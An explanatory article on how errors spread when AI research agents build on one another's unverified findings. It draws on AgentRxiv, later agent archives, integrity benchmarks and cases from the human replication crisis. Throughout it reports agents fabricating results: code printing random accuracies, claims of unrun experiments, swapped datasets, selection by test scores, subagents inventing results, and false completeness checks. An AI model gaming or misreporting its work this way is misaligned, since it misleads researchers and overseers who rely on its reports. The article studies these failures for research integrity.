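# Error propagation when automated researchers build on each other's unverified results

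## What does it mean for automated researchers to build on unverified results?

Error propagation in automated research happens when a mistake in one AI-produced result carries over into later results that rely on it. Human researchers have the same problem and deal with it, slowly and imperfectly, through peer review, repeated experiments and retractions. AI systems now run experiments, write them up and read each other's write-ups before choosing what to try next. Often no person is involved between these steps, so a mistake can pass through several projects in the time a journal takes to find a reviewer.

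A research agent is an AI system, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out one or more stages of research and chooses its own next steps. A statistics package is not a research agent, because a person picks the analysis it runs. Research agents leave their results in a shared store, which is any archive, database or memory where agents write findings and other agents read them, such as a public website of papers or a folder of notes inside one company. A finding is a single claim in that store, such as a measured effect, a theorem or a statement that a method works, so one paper can hold many findings.

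An unverified result is a finding that nothing independent of its author has checked, so an agent rereading its own report does not verify it. The result may still be correct. Errors in a shared store can be accidental or deliberate, and the concern here is mainly accidental errors.

### The research cycle in AgentRxiv

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) introduced an early shared store of this sort, a preprint server for research agents, which posts papers without waiting for peer review. It dates from March 2025 and its models are long out of date, but it is still a good example because it is small enough to follow step by step and Schmidgall and Moor were frank about what went wrong.

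An agent began a project by reviewing five agent-written papers and five from arXiv, where human researchers post theirs. To find the agent-written papers, the server converted the text of every stored paper and the agent's search query into embeddings, long lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects close together. It then ranked the papers by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. To calculate this, it multiplied the two lists entry by entry, added up the products, and divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. A score near 1 means that the lists point in nearly the same direction, so in practice the texts are about the same thing.

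The agents next had to make a plan. They ran on OpenAI's model o3-mini and played roles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer. The humans had given them only a direction, "Improve accuracy on MATH-500 using reasoning and prompt engineering". MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems with known answers. The agents had to invent a way of prompting a weaker model, gpt-4o mini, to solve more of these problems.

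A coding module then wrote a program to test the idea, ran it, scored the result and rewrote the program, while a repair mechanism handled errors that made it crash. Other agents turned the output into a paper. A language model graded the drafts by the reviewing criteria of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the top-scoring draft advanced to the final stages. The system then uploaded the paper, and the next project could retrieve it immediately. On average, a paper took 1.36 hours and cost $3.11.

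Nothing in this loop tests whether the papers it starts from are correct. Cosine similarity measures how closely a paper's subject matches the query, so a paper with an invented accuracy figure can score as high as one with a real figure. Newer systems have much the same gap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the most common kind of agent memory as write-then-retrieve, in which the agent saves its conclusions and later retrieves the ones closest to a query. By default, nothing flags a conclusion that has been retracted or superseded since it was saved.

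### What sharing gained and what it let through

Agents made more progress when they could read earlier agent papers. Over forty papers, the best accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 70.2%, gpt-4o mini's score without any special prompting, to 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor repeated the procedure with agents that could read arXiv but no earlier agent papers, progress nearly stopped after about ten papers, at 73.4% to 73.8%.

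The gap between 73.8% and 78.2% is 22 problems out of 500. Both figures are the best of many attempts on the same problems, so each contains some luck. But three further one-laboratory runs averaged 77.4%, and the winning method also worked on tests that no agent had used to develop it, raising accuracy on a set of US medical licensing questions from 74.9% to 81.6%. Across five language models and four benchmarks, the average improvement was smaller, at 3.3% of the starting score. The benefit looks real, if smaller than the headline number. Sharing also saved time, which gives anyone running research agents another good reason to allow it. Three laboratories working in parallel and reading each other's uploads reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single laboratory had needed 23.

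Schmidgall and Moor found that the results in some of the store's papers did not match the experiments. The repair mechanism often did whatever would clear an error message, which could mean erasing the core of the method or replacing it with a placeholder. Sometimes it wrote code that printed realistic-looking output without running an experiment, using random flags to set the accuracy. In other projects, the system used up its allotted attempts without getting the program to run properly. It then generally disclosed in its report that the method had not been properly tested, but in some reports it gave plausible numbers anyway.

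Fabrication means reporting a number that was never produced or an experiment that was never run, whether or not there was any intent to deceive. For example, a repair routine that deletes a crashing function and prints a plausible score has fabricated a result.

Because of this, humans checked each program's code and output before Schmidgall and Moor reported an accuracy. They also named error propagation among the risks of such pipelines. However, they do not describe the human check as a step before uploading a paper, and other agents could read an upload as soon as it arrived. The check therefore protected people who read the published accuracy curves, but it did much less for an agent doing its literature review, which may well have been reading about a method whose score came from a random flag.

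### Agent archives in late 2026

AgentRxiv was a local web application. Several public archives for AI-written research now exist, and they ask quite different things of a paper.

*aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents an archive for human and AI authors that accepts a submission when at least three of five language-model reviewers vote for it. Agents can upload and retrieve papers through a programming interface. The archive was online by December 2025, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *aiXiv* (2025). GenRxiv instead requires a human author to sign in with a researcher ID and confirm that they have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy, however much of it an AI produced.

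MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched in November 2026, has no editor-in-chief. Its software enforces the rules, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track. Agents earn the right to publish by writing adequate reviews of other papers, and where possible each paper's reviewers come from different model families, so that they are less likely to share blind spots.

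The largest trial so far is linked to AgentRxiv through Schmidgall, who co-led it at alphaXiv. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 936 agents from 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared server, along with their code and data. Smaller projects include Agent4Science and ClawReview. Agent4Science, which UChicago CS presents as a social network for science, lets agents share, review and debate papers. ClawReview accepts a paper after enough positive reviews from other agents, but its developer described the response so far as "close to zero" in *ai agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers*.

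Much of what automated researchers share never appears in a public archive. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked in separate workspaces and shared findings on a common forum. They also uploaded snapshots of their code for one another, and Anthropic kept the logs outside the workspaces so that no agent could accidentally delete them. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), teams of agents read and updated a common record of experiments, including failed ones, to avoid repeating failures. *Agora* (2026) uses Git, a version-control system, as the shared store for agents that have no manager, conversation or file system in common. An agent that joins such a project late has little information beyond what is in the store.

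### What exactly is wrong when something is wrong

The word "error" can describe different situations in a shared store, and they call for different responses. In the simplest case, the finding is false. For example, a paper in the store states that a prompting trick raises accuracy by four points, but the gain came from a random flag and the trick does nothing. Somebody should correct or retract the finding so that nobody keeps relying on it.

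A finding can also rest on an earlier finding that is wrong. A dependency is the relation between a finding and an earlier one on which it rests. In mathematics, for example, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model in October 2026 and withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) recounts. OpenAI attributed the problem to a sign error that broke an argument in one manuscript, according to the summary of its notice in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The other two were withdrawn because they used a related construction. A reader could have checked every new step in either of those two and found no error, even though the theorem was unproved.

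A finding without a valid proof can still be true. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts in that release, and some of the revisions repaired proofs. Where a repair left the theorem unchanged, the original claim was correct despite its faulty proof.

AgentRxiv produced an experimental version of the same problem. Some plans relied on a temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, but used models for which OpenAI had disabled that setting. When the program crashed, the agent removed the setting, then wrote the paper as if it had been used. Any accuracy in such a paper could be real, but it came from a different experiment than the one described. This is a misattribution, a real number reported as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. The paper is therefore no evidence of whether the method it describes works.

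It helps if the store records observations separately from their interpretations. *AReaL-RSI* (2026), a system in which research agents share a memory, gives each entry separate fields for the observed result, the proposed interpretation, the test conditions and the remaining uncertainty, along with references to the supporting records. With entries like these, a reader could reject the interpretation in the temperature case and keep the number.

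Dependencies are harder to identify in experimental work than in proofs, because a paper can draw on an earlier finding without its results depending on that finding. One AgentRxiv paper introduced a technique called Progressive Confidence Cascade, and a later one offered an improved version, PCC+. If the first paper's accuracy had been invented, PCC+ would have been a poor choice of project, but its own accuracy would stand as long as it was honestly measured on the 500 problems. A claim that PCC+ beat the original by two points would fail if it relied on the first paper's figure. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, says that a bad finding that has steered dozens of later experiments "contaminates everything downstream of it". This is right about the wasted effort, but too strong as a claim that all the later results are false. Distinguishing results that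 depend on a bad finding from those that were only prompted by it requires provenance, the record of which data, code, runs and earlier findings produced each result. A list of the papers an agent read is not enough.

Checks also differ in what they can catch. A rerun executes the original code on the original data to see whether it reproduces the reported numbers. It would expose a report whose numbers no program ever printed. But it could easily miss the AgentRxiv programs that printed made-up accuracies, because a second run would print made-up accuracies again, and with a fixed random seed they would be identical. It would also miss the absent temperature setting, because the code would run exactly as before. To catch either problem, someone would have to read the code and compare it with the paper.

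A replication tests the same claim with new data, new code or both. It takes more work than a rerun, often about as much as the original research, but it gives evidence about whether the claim is true, which a rerun may not. It is a weaker guide to whether the first paper had good grounds for the claim. If the prompting method with the temperature setting works, a replication will succeed even if the first paper never tested the method, and that paper will then appear confirmed.

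## How do wrong results get into agents' findings, and how often?

A research agent that retrieves an earlier paper often sees only its text, not its code and logs. Most kinds of mistake leave no trace in the text. Besides fabrication and misattribution, which both occurred in AgentRxiv, at least four other kinds matter: data leakage, selective reporting, a bug mistaken for an effect, and a correct number interpreted wrongly.

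### Six kinds of wrong finding

A fabrication can be much smaller than AgentRxiv's random accuracies. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined papers by nine AI agents alongside the files that the agents had left behind. One agent claimed ten random seeds (repeats that differ only in their chance elements), but its records showed nine. Someone reading only the paper would have no reason to doubt the claim. Readers can spot a fabrication from the text mainly when its figures conflict, for instance between the abstract and a table. Human reviewers of papers from FARS, an automated research system, mentioned internal contradictions in 13% of their reviews, as Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS*.

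Misattributions are harder to spot because the number is a real result attached to the wrong thing. One agent reported that its quantum-computing method multiplied the count of a basic operation by 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds. Another credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was comparing against. Someone without the files could hardly have caught either error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers they labelled by hand were misattributed.

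Data leakage happens when a model learns from data later used to test it. If an agent mistakenly includes the test set in its training data, the score will be too high, but the paper will describe an ordinary split. A later agent might become suspicious if the score were implausibly good, but a small boost would look like a real improvement.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval submitted the best of many near-identical training runs and barely disclosed it. Readers who do not know how many runs there were cannot account for the luck in the best one.

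A bug can also produce what looks like a discovery. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had an agent look for ways to detect when a model's input data has drifted from the kind the model can handle. The agent got a negative result on one model, and then a second model seemed to reverse it. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. Without that check, the paper could have reported a reversal, backed by genuine program output and an honest description of what the agent thought it had done. A later reader might have wondered why the two models disagreed, but could not have found the bug, because rerunning the code would have reproduced it.

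In the same project, the agent also drew a wrong conclusion from sound numbers. It tried six statistics taken from the model's internals, found that none of them helped, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original human study, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A later agent has a chance of catching this error, because the paper includes both the evidence and the claim that overreaches it. An AI reviewer that could see only the finished PDF made much the same objection as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not rule out the rest.

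### What a reader misses without the logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much harder it is to detect flaws in automated research from the system's paper alone. They tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments were carefully controlled.

Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle that could not have appeared in the models' training data. A hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject each row of coloured shapes. The researchers looked for four flaws: choosing convenient benchmarks, data leakage, choosing flattering metrics, and using test scores to choose which experiment to report.

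To look for leakage, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limited any legitimate score to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its twenty runs and 97.48% in another. It had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or one it had made up, rather than using the test data, and its papers sometimes left this out. The researchers could tell the scores were impossible because they knew about the flipped labels, but an ordinary reader would have seen only an excellent result.

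Each system chose among candidate experiments using a scoring mechanism that had access to test results, which researchers are supposed to consult only once, at the end. To test how this affected selection, Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores alone, so that the candidate that had done worst during development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore liable to report lucky test scores as evidence of a better method.

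The other two flaws looked more like carelessness than cheating. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four benchmarks on the list, and its choice of metric depended on which one the instructions mentioned first. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easier benchmarks, but only when it could see the best previous scores.

For each flaw, Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and asked it to detect which ones did. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time with the paper, logs and code. For data leakage, the figures were 45.5% and 80.0%. The auditor still raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had also planted some of the flaws by hand, including the leakage, so natural cases could be harder to find. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*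 (2026) quotes similar figures from a 2026 publication by Luo and colleagues, 53.7% from the manuscript and 81.5% with the workflow records.

A stronger auditor would probably find more problems in the logs, but it could not find nearly as many from the paper alone, because the text of a paper with leaked data may contain no evidence of the leak. If a shared store holds only papers, the agents reading them could therefore miss such errors, however capable they become.

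### How often papers failed an integrity check

The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined came from a benchmark that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. Nine agents, built on frontier models as of August 2026, each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers.

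Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and full instructions on what the follow-up had to show and how the agent had to behave. For example, every number in its paper had to trace to an entry in the logs. The agents had internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the system could relaunch it up to five times to review and improve its work.

An AI judge running on GPT-6 Astra then reviewed the paper, code and logs. It first checked integrity with a list of questions tailored to each problem, and a single failed question failed the paper. It also checked whether the submission was complete and whether it met the scientist's standard. The judge graded everything four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed.

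No paper passed all the tests, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not done in 68. Many papers had more than one problem. In 23, the agent developed its method using data it should have held out for the final test. Only two papers presented a number typed into the program as if the program had computed it.

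Part of the explanation is that agents trusted their own checks too easily. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and saw this in 58. In one of them, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script covered only one setting. It then based its completeness check on the script's list of experiments instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never been scheduled. The agent kept trusting the check in later reviews, so the error propagated within a single project before any other agent had read the work.

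### Where errors stopped in one experiment

Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and had the papers' original authors grade the output. A main agent ran each project and could hand tasks to subagents. In the logs, Kirgis and colleagues found five instances of subagents inventing or misrepresenting results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five, and none appeared in a final draft.

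The errors did not spread past a handover between agents. The receiving agent had been told not to accept the result without checking it, and could examine the work because it was still inside the project. In AgentRxiv, the next agent to receive a result was outside the project, reading a finished paper. This suggests that a check before upload is more useful than the same check afterwards, when the logs may be unavailable and other agents may already have read the paper.

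The main agent caught all five of the invented results counted, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Kirgis and colleagues did not run the projects without the instruction to double-check, so we don't know how many of the five the agent would have caught anyway. The count would also leave out any invented result that both the agent and the humans reading the logs missed.

The double-checking also did little to correct mistakes of interpretation. The inference from six failed statistics to "no such signal" remained in the finished paper. AI reviewers had repeatedly objected to the draft, and the agent had mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. The original authors rejected both papers. The main agent seems to have found it much easier to establish whether a subagent's result was real than to judge what a real result showed.

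### Why these are not error rates for a shared store

The judge failed a whole paper for a single lapse, so 114 failures in 135 papers do not mean that 84% of the findings in an agent archive are false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also counted the integrity questions individually and found that 469 of 2,376 had failed, or about one in five. Some of these lapses may not invalidate the main result. For example, one agent claimed 400 epochs of training (passes through the training data), but its logs showed 320. The claim is false, but the method might work just as well. A paper with a wrong result can also pass the check, because an agent can honestly report a badly designed experiment.

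The tasks were also unusually hard. The agents had to carry out research that a specialist considered worth publishing, to that specialist's requirements, and had many opportunities to fall short and gloss over it. FARS chose its own projects, which were short and narrow, and checked the numbers in its drafts against the source files. Tang and colleagues report that volunteer reviewers with access to its code and logs flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers, or 28%. Those reviews were finished by April 2026, so FARS used earlier models, yet its failure rate was lower. The difference probably reflects the tasks and the graders more than the agents. The FARS figure also depends on what counts as a violation. Reviewers formally flagged a problem in 17% of reviews, but 44% of reviews described at least one of the failures on the audit's list, such as an unfair comparison.

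Other reported rates are also specific to their settings. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a 2025 evaluation in which Beel and colleagues found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts. It also cites SciIntegrity-Bench, a test designed to put agents in integrity dilemmas, where 34.2% of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output.

The pass rate also depends on the judge. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded all 135 papers, including 15 of its own. It passed 11 of those, more than for any other agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade a sample of 30 papers from the benchmark, and it passed 12 where the official judge had passed 6. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents cleanest, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. Nobody has established which judge is closer to a careful human. Lee and colleagues compared the official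 judge with the scientists, and the two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its research goal. However, they did not ask the scientists to audit papers against the logs, which is what the integrity check does.

Finally, the models are changing quickly. Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of its 15 papers, while Claude Opus 5.5, running in the same software, passed on four. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. A failure rate measured on last summer's models may already be too high for new uploads. But a shared store also keeps its old papers, and unless someone rechecks or removes them, an agent searching it in 2027 will still retrieve work by agents that failed the check on every paper.

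## What does the replication crisis in human science show about compounding errors?

The replication crisis is the discovery, mostly since the early 2010s, that many published scientific results are not reproduced when other researchers repeat the work. Its best-known figures measure how many findings are unreliable but not how much later research relied on those findings, which is what matters for compounding errors. Two well-documented cases, one in genetics and one in muscle disease, provide some evidence of that reliance.

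### How often findings replicate

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and registered them publicly before running the studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time.

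On average, the replications had a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported (their statistical power), so weak replications do not explain the drop. If all 97 original positive results had been real and that large, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 were. Half of the results in cognitive psychology held up (21 of 42), compared with a quarter in social psychology (14 of 55).

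Other fields have similar problems. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) repeated 50 laboratory experiments from 23 high-impact papers. The newest large project is part of SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. Its paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education.

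| Field | Date of original papers | Replications significant in the original direction | Effect size in the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2008 | 35 of 97 (36%) | Mean correlation 0.20, down from 0.40 |
| Cancer biology | 2010–2012 | 42 of 97 (43%) | Median 85% smaller |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 2009–2018 | 151 of 274 (55%) | Median correlation 0.10, down from 0.25 |

These percentages don't measure how many findings are true. A replication can fail because the effect appears only under narrower conditions than the original team thought, or because the second team made a mistake. The rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions to their results and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

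The shrinking effects are harder to explain away. Some shrinkage is normal, because the replicators mostly chose positive results, and a study is more likely to come out positive when luck has pushed its estimate up. But a drop in correlation from 0.25 to 0.10 means one variable accounts for about 1% of the variation in another instead of about 6%. Anyone who planned a follow-up around a correlation of 0.25 would have recruited far too few people to detect one of 0.10.

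### Twenty-five years of depression genes

Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* that direct replications are rare. Many people nonetheless believe that research which builds on a finding has reproduced it along the way. In the genetics of depression, researchers did try to repeat the early findings, often without success, but the field continued to build on them.

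In the 1990s, scanning a whole genome was too expensive for most studies, so researchers picked candidate genes that seemed biologically likely to matter. The favourite was 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of repeated DNA that comes in a short and a long version and helps control a gene involved in transporting serotonin. Small early studies linked it to depression, but later ones disagreed. In the early 2000s, Caspi and colleagues proposed that the results differed because stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version. By July 2018, their paper had more than 8,000 citations.

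Many researchers therefore took the failed replications as a sign that the hypothesis needed refining. Some looked for interactions with stress, and others tried different variants of the same genes. By 2013, according to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a literature search on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes.

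*Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* describes a 2019 study in which Border and colleagues tested 18 of the genes most studied for depression and found little sign that they mattered. They had published their analysis plan in advance, and their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, compared with a median of 345 in 103 earlier studies of genes and environment. Across 16 specific variants, eight measures of depression and five measures of adversity, one very small association passed the significance threshold, and no interaction between a variant and adversity did. One gene, DRD2, showed an association when they combined its variants, but in only one of the two datasets. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain these results, because childhood trauma clearly predicted depression in the same data, and simulations showed that the test would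 have detected effects large enough for small studies to find even if half the diagnoses had been random.

The later studies inherited the early hypothesis, but most collected their own data, so their results did not depend on the early findings the way a theorem depends on a lemma. They tested the hypothesis with the same weak methods, which kept producing new false positives that looked like independent confirmation. A field can therefore accumulate wrong findings around an early mistake even if nobody copies a wrong number.

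Combining the studies did not solve the problem. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covered 39 studies of 5-HTTLPR and 6,836 patients and found a small but significant effect. But a pooled estimate depends on the studies that go into it, and journals had published a skewed selection. Among the 103 gene-environment studies, 96% of the new findings were significant, compared with 27% of the replication attempts.

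The correction has been uneven since 2019. The 2023 relaxin-3 study cites the large test to support moving away from candidate genes. The 2021 paper *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* found no link for any of its six genes but still recommended studying them in more detail. The June 2026 systematic review *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* still collected candidate-gene results, though it warned that a large, reliable interaction with any single common variant is statistically unlikely.

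### A belief that grew through citation

The second case involved much less new data. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through the English-language papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in, and injures, the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations among them.

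Ten of the papers most important to the argument contained experimental data on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories and examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the experimental data. The laboratory that produced them had also written two of the six critical papers, and it left one of those two out of all its later discussions of β amyloid.

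Review articles then multiplied the apparent support. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 chains from the papers to the experiments, but all the support still comes from the same four experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while chains of supportive citations grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by a single research group were on 95% of the chains.

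Some claims also grew stronger as authors repeated them. One early paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. In another case, three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over the next ten years, those three citations became part of 7,848 chains of supportive citations.

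This affected what researchers did as well as what they believed. Seventeen papers described animal or cell models of the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to the experimental data went to the four supportive papers. A mouse that overproduces the protein is a good model only if patients' muscles overproduce it too. Measurements of the mice may have been accurate, but their relevance to patients depended on the disputed claim. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant applications that mentioned the claim, and eight of them contained biased citations or unsupported statements of fact.

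None of this requires dishonesty. In the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop describes leaving a contrary twin study out of talks for a year or two, despite knowing it well and having collaborated with its authors. The study was hard to remember because it did not fit the pattern Bishop had in mind.

Greenberg's case shows that a community can become far more confident than its evidence justifies. It does not show that the claim was false, because Greenberg ran no experiments to test it. It also does not show how often such overconfidence occurs, because it covers only one claim, which was chosen for its influence.

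### How much false work did anyone rely on?

"Crisis" arguably overstates the damage, because a false finding that everyone ignores wastes little beyond the original study. ReproSci's *Fly immunity* is the page of a project that set out to check the major claims of 400 articles on fruit-fly immunity against later publications. It says that researchers often contradict wrong claims discreetly, discuss them informally or just ignore them. Experts generally know which claims are wrong, but newcomers may not and can waste time building on them.

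In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks out ideas worth testing in patients. They are concerned that the machine selects many irreproducible findings, but say judging its performance also requires knowing how often it correctly rejects ideas and how often it misses real effects. A screening stage can tolerate some false alarms if a later stage catches them and their consequences are acceptable.

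Building on unverified results can waste a lot of money and effort. Errington, Mathur and colleagues cite the ALS Therapy Development Institute, which tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of motor neurone disease and found that none worked, although earlier research had reported benefits in that model. Eight of the compounds also failed in clinical trials, which cost millions and involved thousands of participants.

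The argument about exaggeration is therefore right that a 50% replication rate does not mean that half of later science is based on unreliable findings. But the depression and myositis cases show that a popular but weak finding can shape a field for a decade or more. A few influential errors probably do more harm than many obscure ones, but each error counts equally in an average replication rate.

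### What carries over to research agents

Low statistical power is also a problem for automated researchers, but they can often fix it more easily. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the right ones, while the 5% threshold lets through 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 36% of their positive results are false. With 20% power, they detect only 20 right ideas but still get 45 false positives, and the false share rises to 69%. The same arithmetic applies when agents compare methods on a small benchmark. On the 500 mathematics problems that AgentRxiv used, a method with a true accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points (the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 500), so a two-point gain could easily be luck. An agent can often settle the matter by adding test problems or random seeds, which takes only computing time,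 while a psychologist would have to recruit more volunteers.

Even careful people analyse the same data differently, and this flexibility could do more harm with agents. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises another part of SCORE, in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses came very close to the original effect size, although 74% reached the same conclusion. Agents can try many more analyses than people can, which leaves more room for selective reporting like that seen in InnovationEval. If a wrong idea gets twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). However, software can log every attempt automatically, and human researchers rarely keep such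 a complete record.

The rewards are different too. People need publications to get jobs and grants, and positive results are easier to publish. An agent has no career, and its operator could score an honestly reported null result as highly as a success, which is easier than changing how universities hire. But a pipeline can still favour positive results if it selects by score. AgentRxiv, for example, used scores both to revise its programs and to choose among its drafts. A system that keeps only what scores well can fill its shared store with lucky results, just as a journal can.

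Replication should also take less time and money when agents do the research, because they can save their code, data and logs as they work. The cancer project completed only 50 of its 193 planned experiments, partly because the original papers left out so much. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan sample sizes were publicly accessible for only four of the 193. In SCORE, reanalysts got at least approximately the original result for 91% of papers when both data and code had been shared, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Researchers who share may also be more careful, so sharing may not account for the whole difference. Rerunning an analysis is no substitute for a replication, though, and research that needs laboratory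 animals or patients will stay slow and expensive even if agents design it.

Errington, Mathur and colleagues warn that an original experiment and every replication of it can share a design flaw. This happens even among people who trained in different places and have no wish to agree. Agents that run on the same model are more likely to make the same mistake, so agreement among five of them may provide much less evidence than agreement among five laboratories.

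Automated researchers can also produce a literature much faster than people can. At AgentRxiv's average pace, a single automated laboratory could in two weeks write as many papers as Greenberg's network contains. People took about fifteen years to write those papers, which gave critics time to run experiments, even if few people cited the results. Faster work could also speed up correction, but only if agents spend some of the time they save on checking.

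Agents may also lack the informal knowledge that protects human experts. A language model may have learned from its training data that researchers no longer trust 5-HTTLPR, but it cannot have learned this way about doubts over a finding that another agent uploaded last week. For recent work, an agent is like the newcomer to fly immunity, and it will learn of a failed replication only if someone has recorded it where the agent looks.

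## How many later findings can one wrong result spoil?

The damage from a wrong finding depends largely on how later findings are connected to it. A simple probability model shows why, although real research often violates its assumptions. In this model, a finding is sound if it contains no mistake of its own and every earlier finding it needs is also sound.

### Chains

Suppose each finding in a chain depends on the one before it, and each has a 10% chance of containing a new mistake. The second finding has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of being sound, and the tenth has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). On average, only one of the ten findings contains a new mistake, but about four are unsound, because a mistake makes every later finding unsound too.

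This worry is much older than AI. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace it to the philosopher David Hume. They point out that if proofs average one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

Checking each finding before anyone builds on it helps a lot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 findings are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones and passes every right one. The check then admits 920 findings, of which 20, or 2.2%, are wrong. If agents redo whatever fails until something passes, all ten findings in a chain of ten will be right about 80% of the time.

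Real checks also reject good work. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested raised false alarms on 30% of sound projects, even when it had the logs and code. If the imaginary check did the same, only 630 right findings would pass, along with the same 20 wrong ones, and the share of passed findings that are wrong would rise to 3.1%. False alarms therefore make a chain less reliable as well as slower, because each time rejected work is redone, a wrong result may pass the check.

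| Length of chain | Sound with no check | Sound if the check catches 80% of wrong findings | Sound if it also rejects 30% of right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 80% | 73% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 33% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 11% | 4% |

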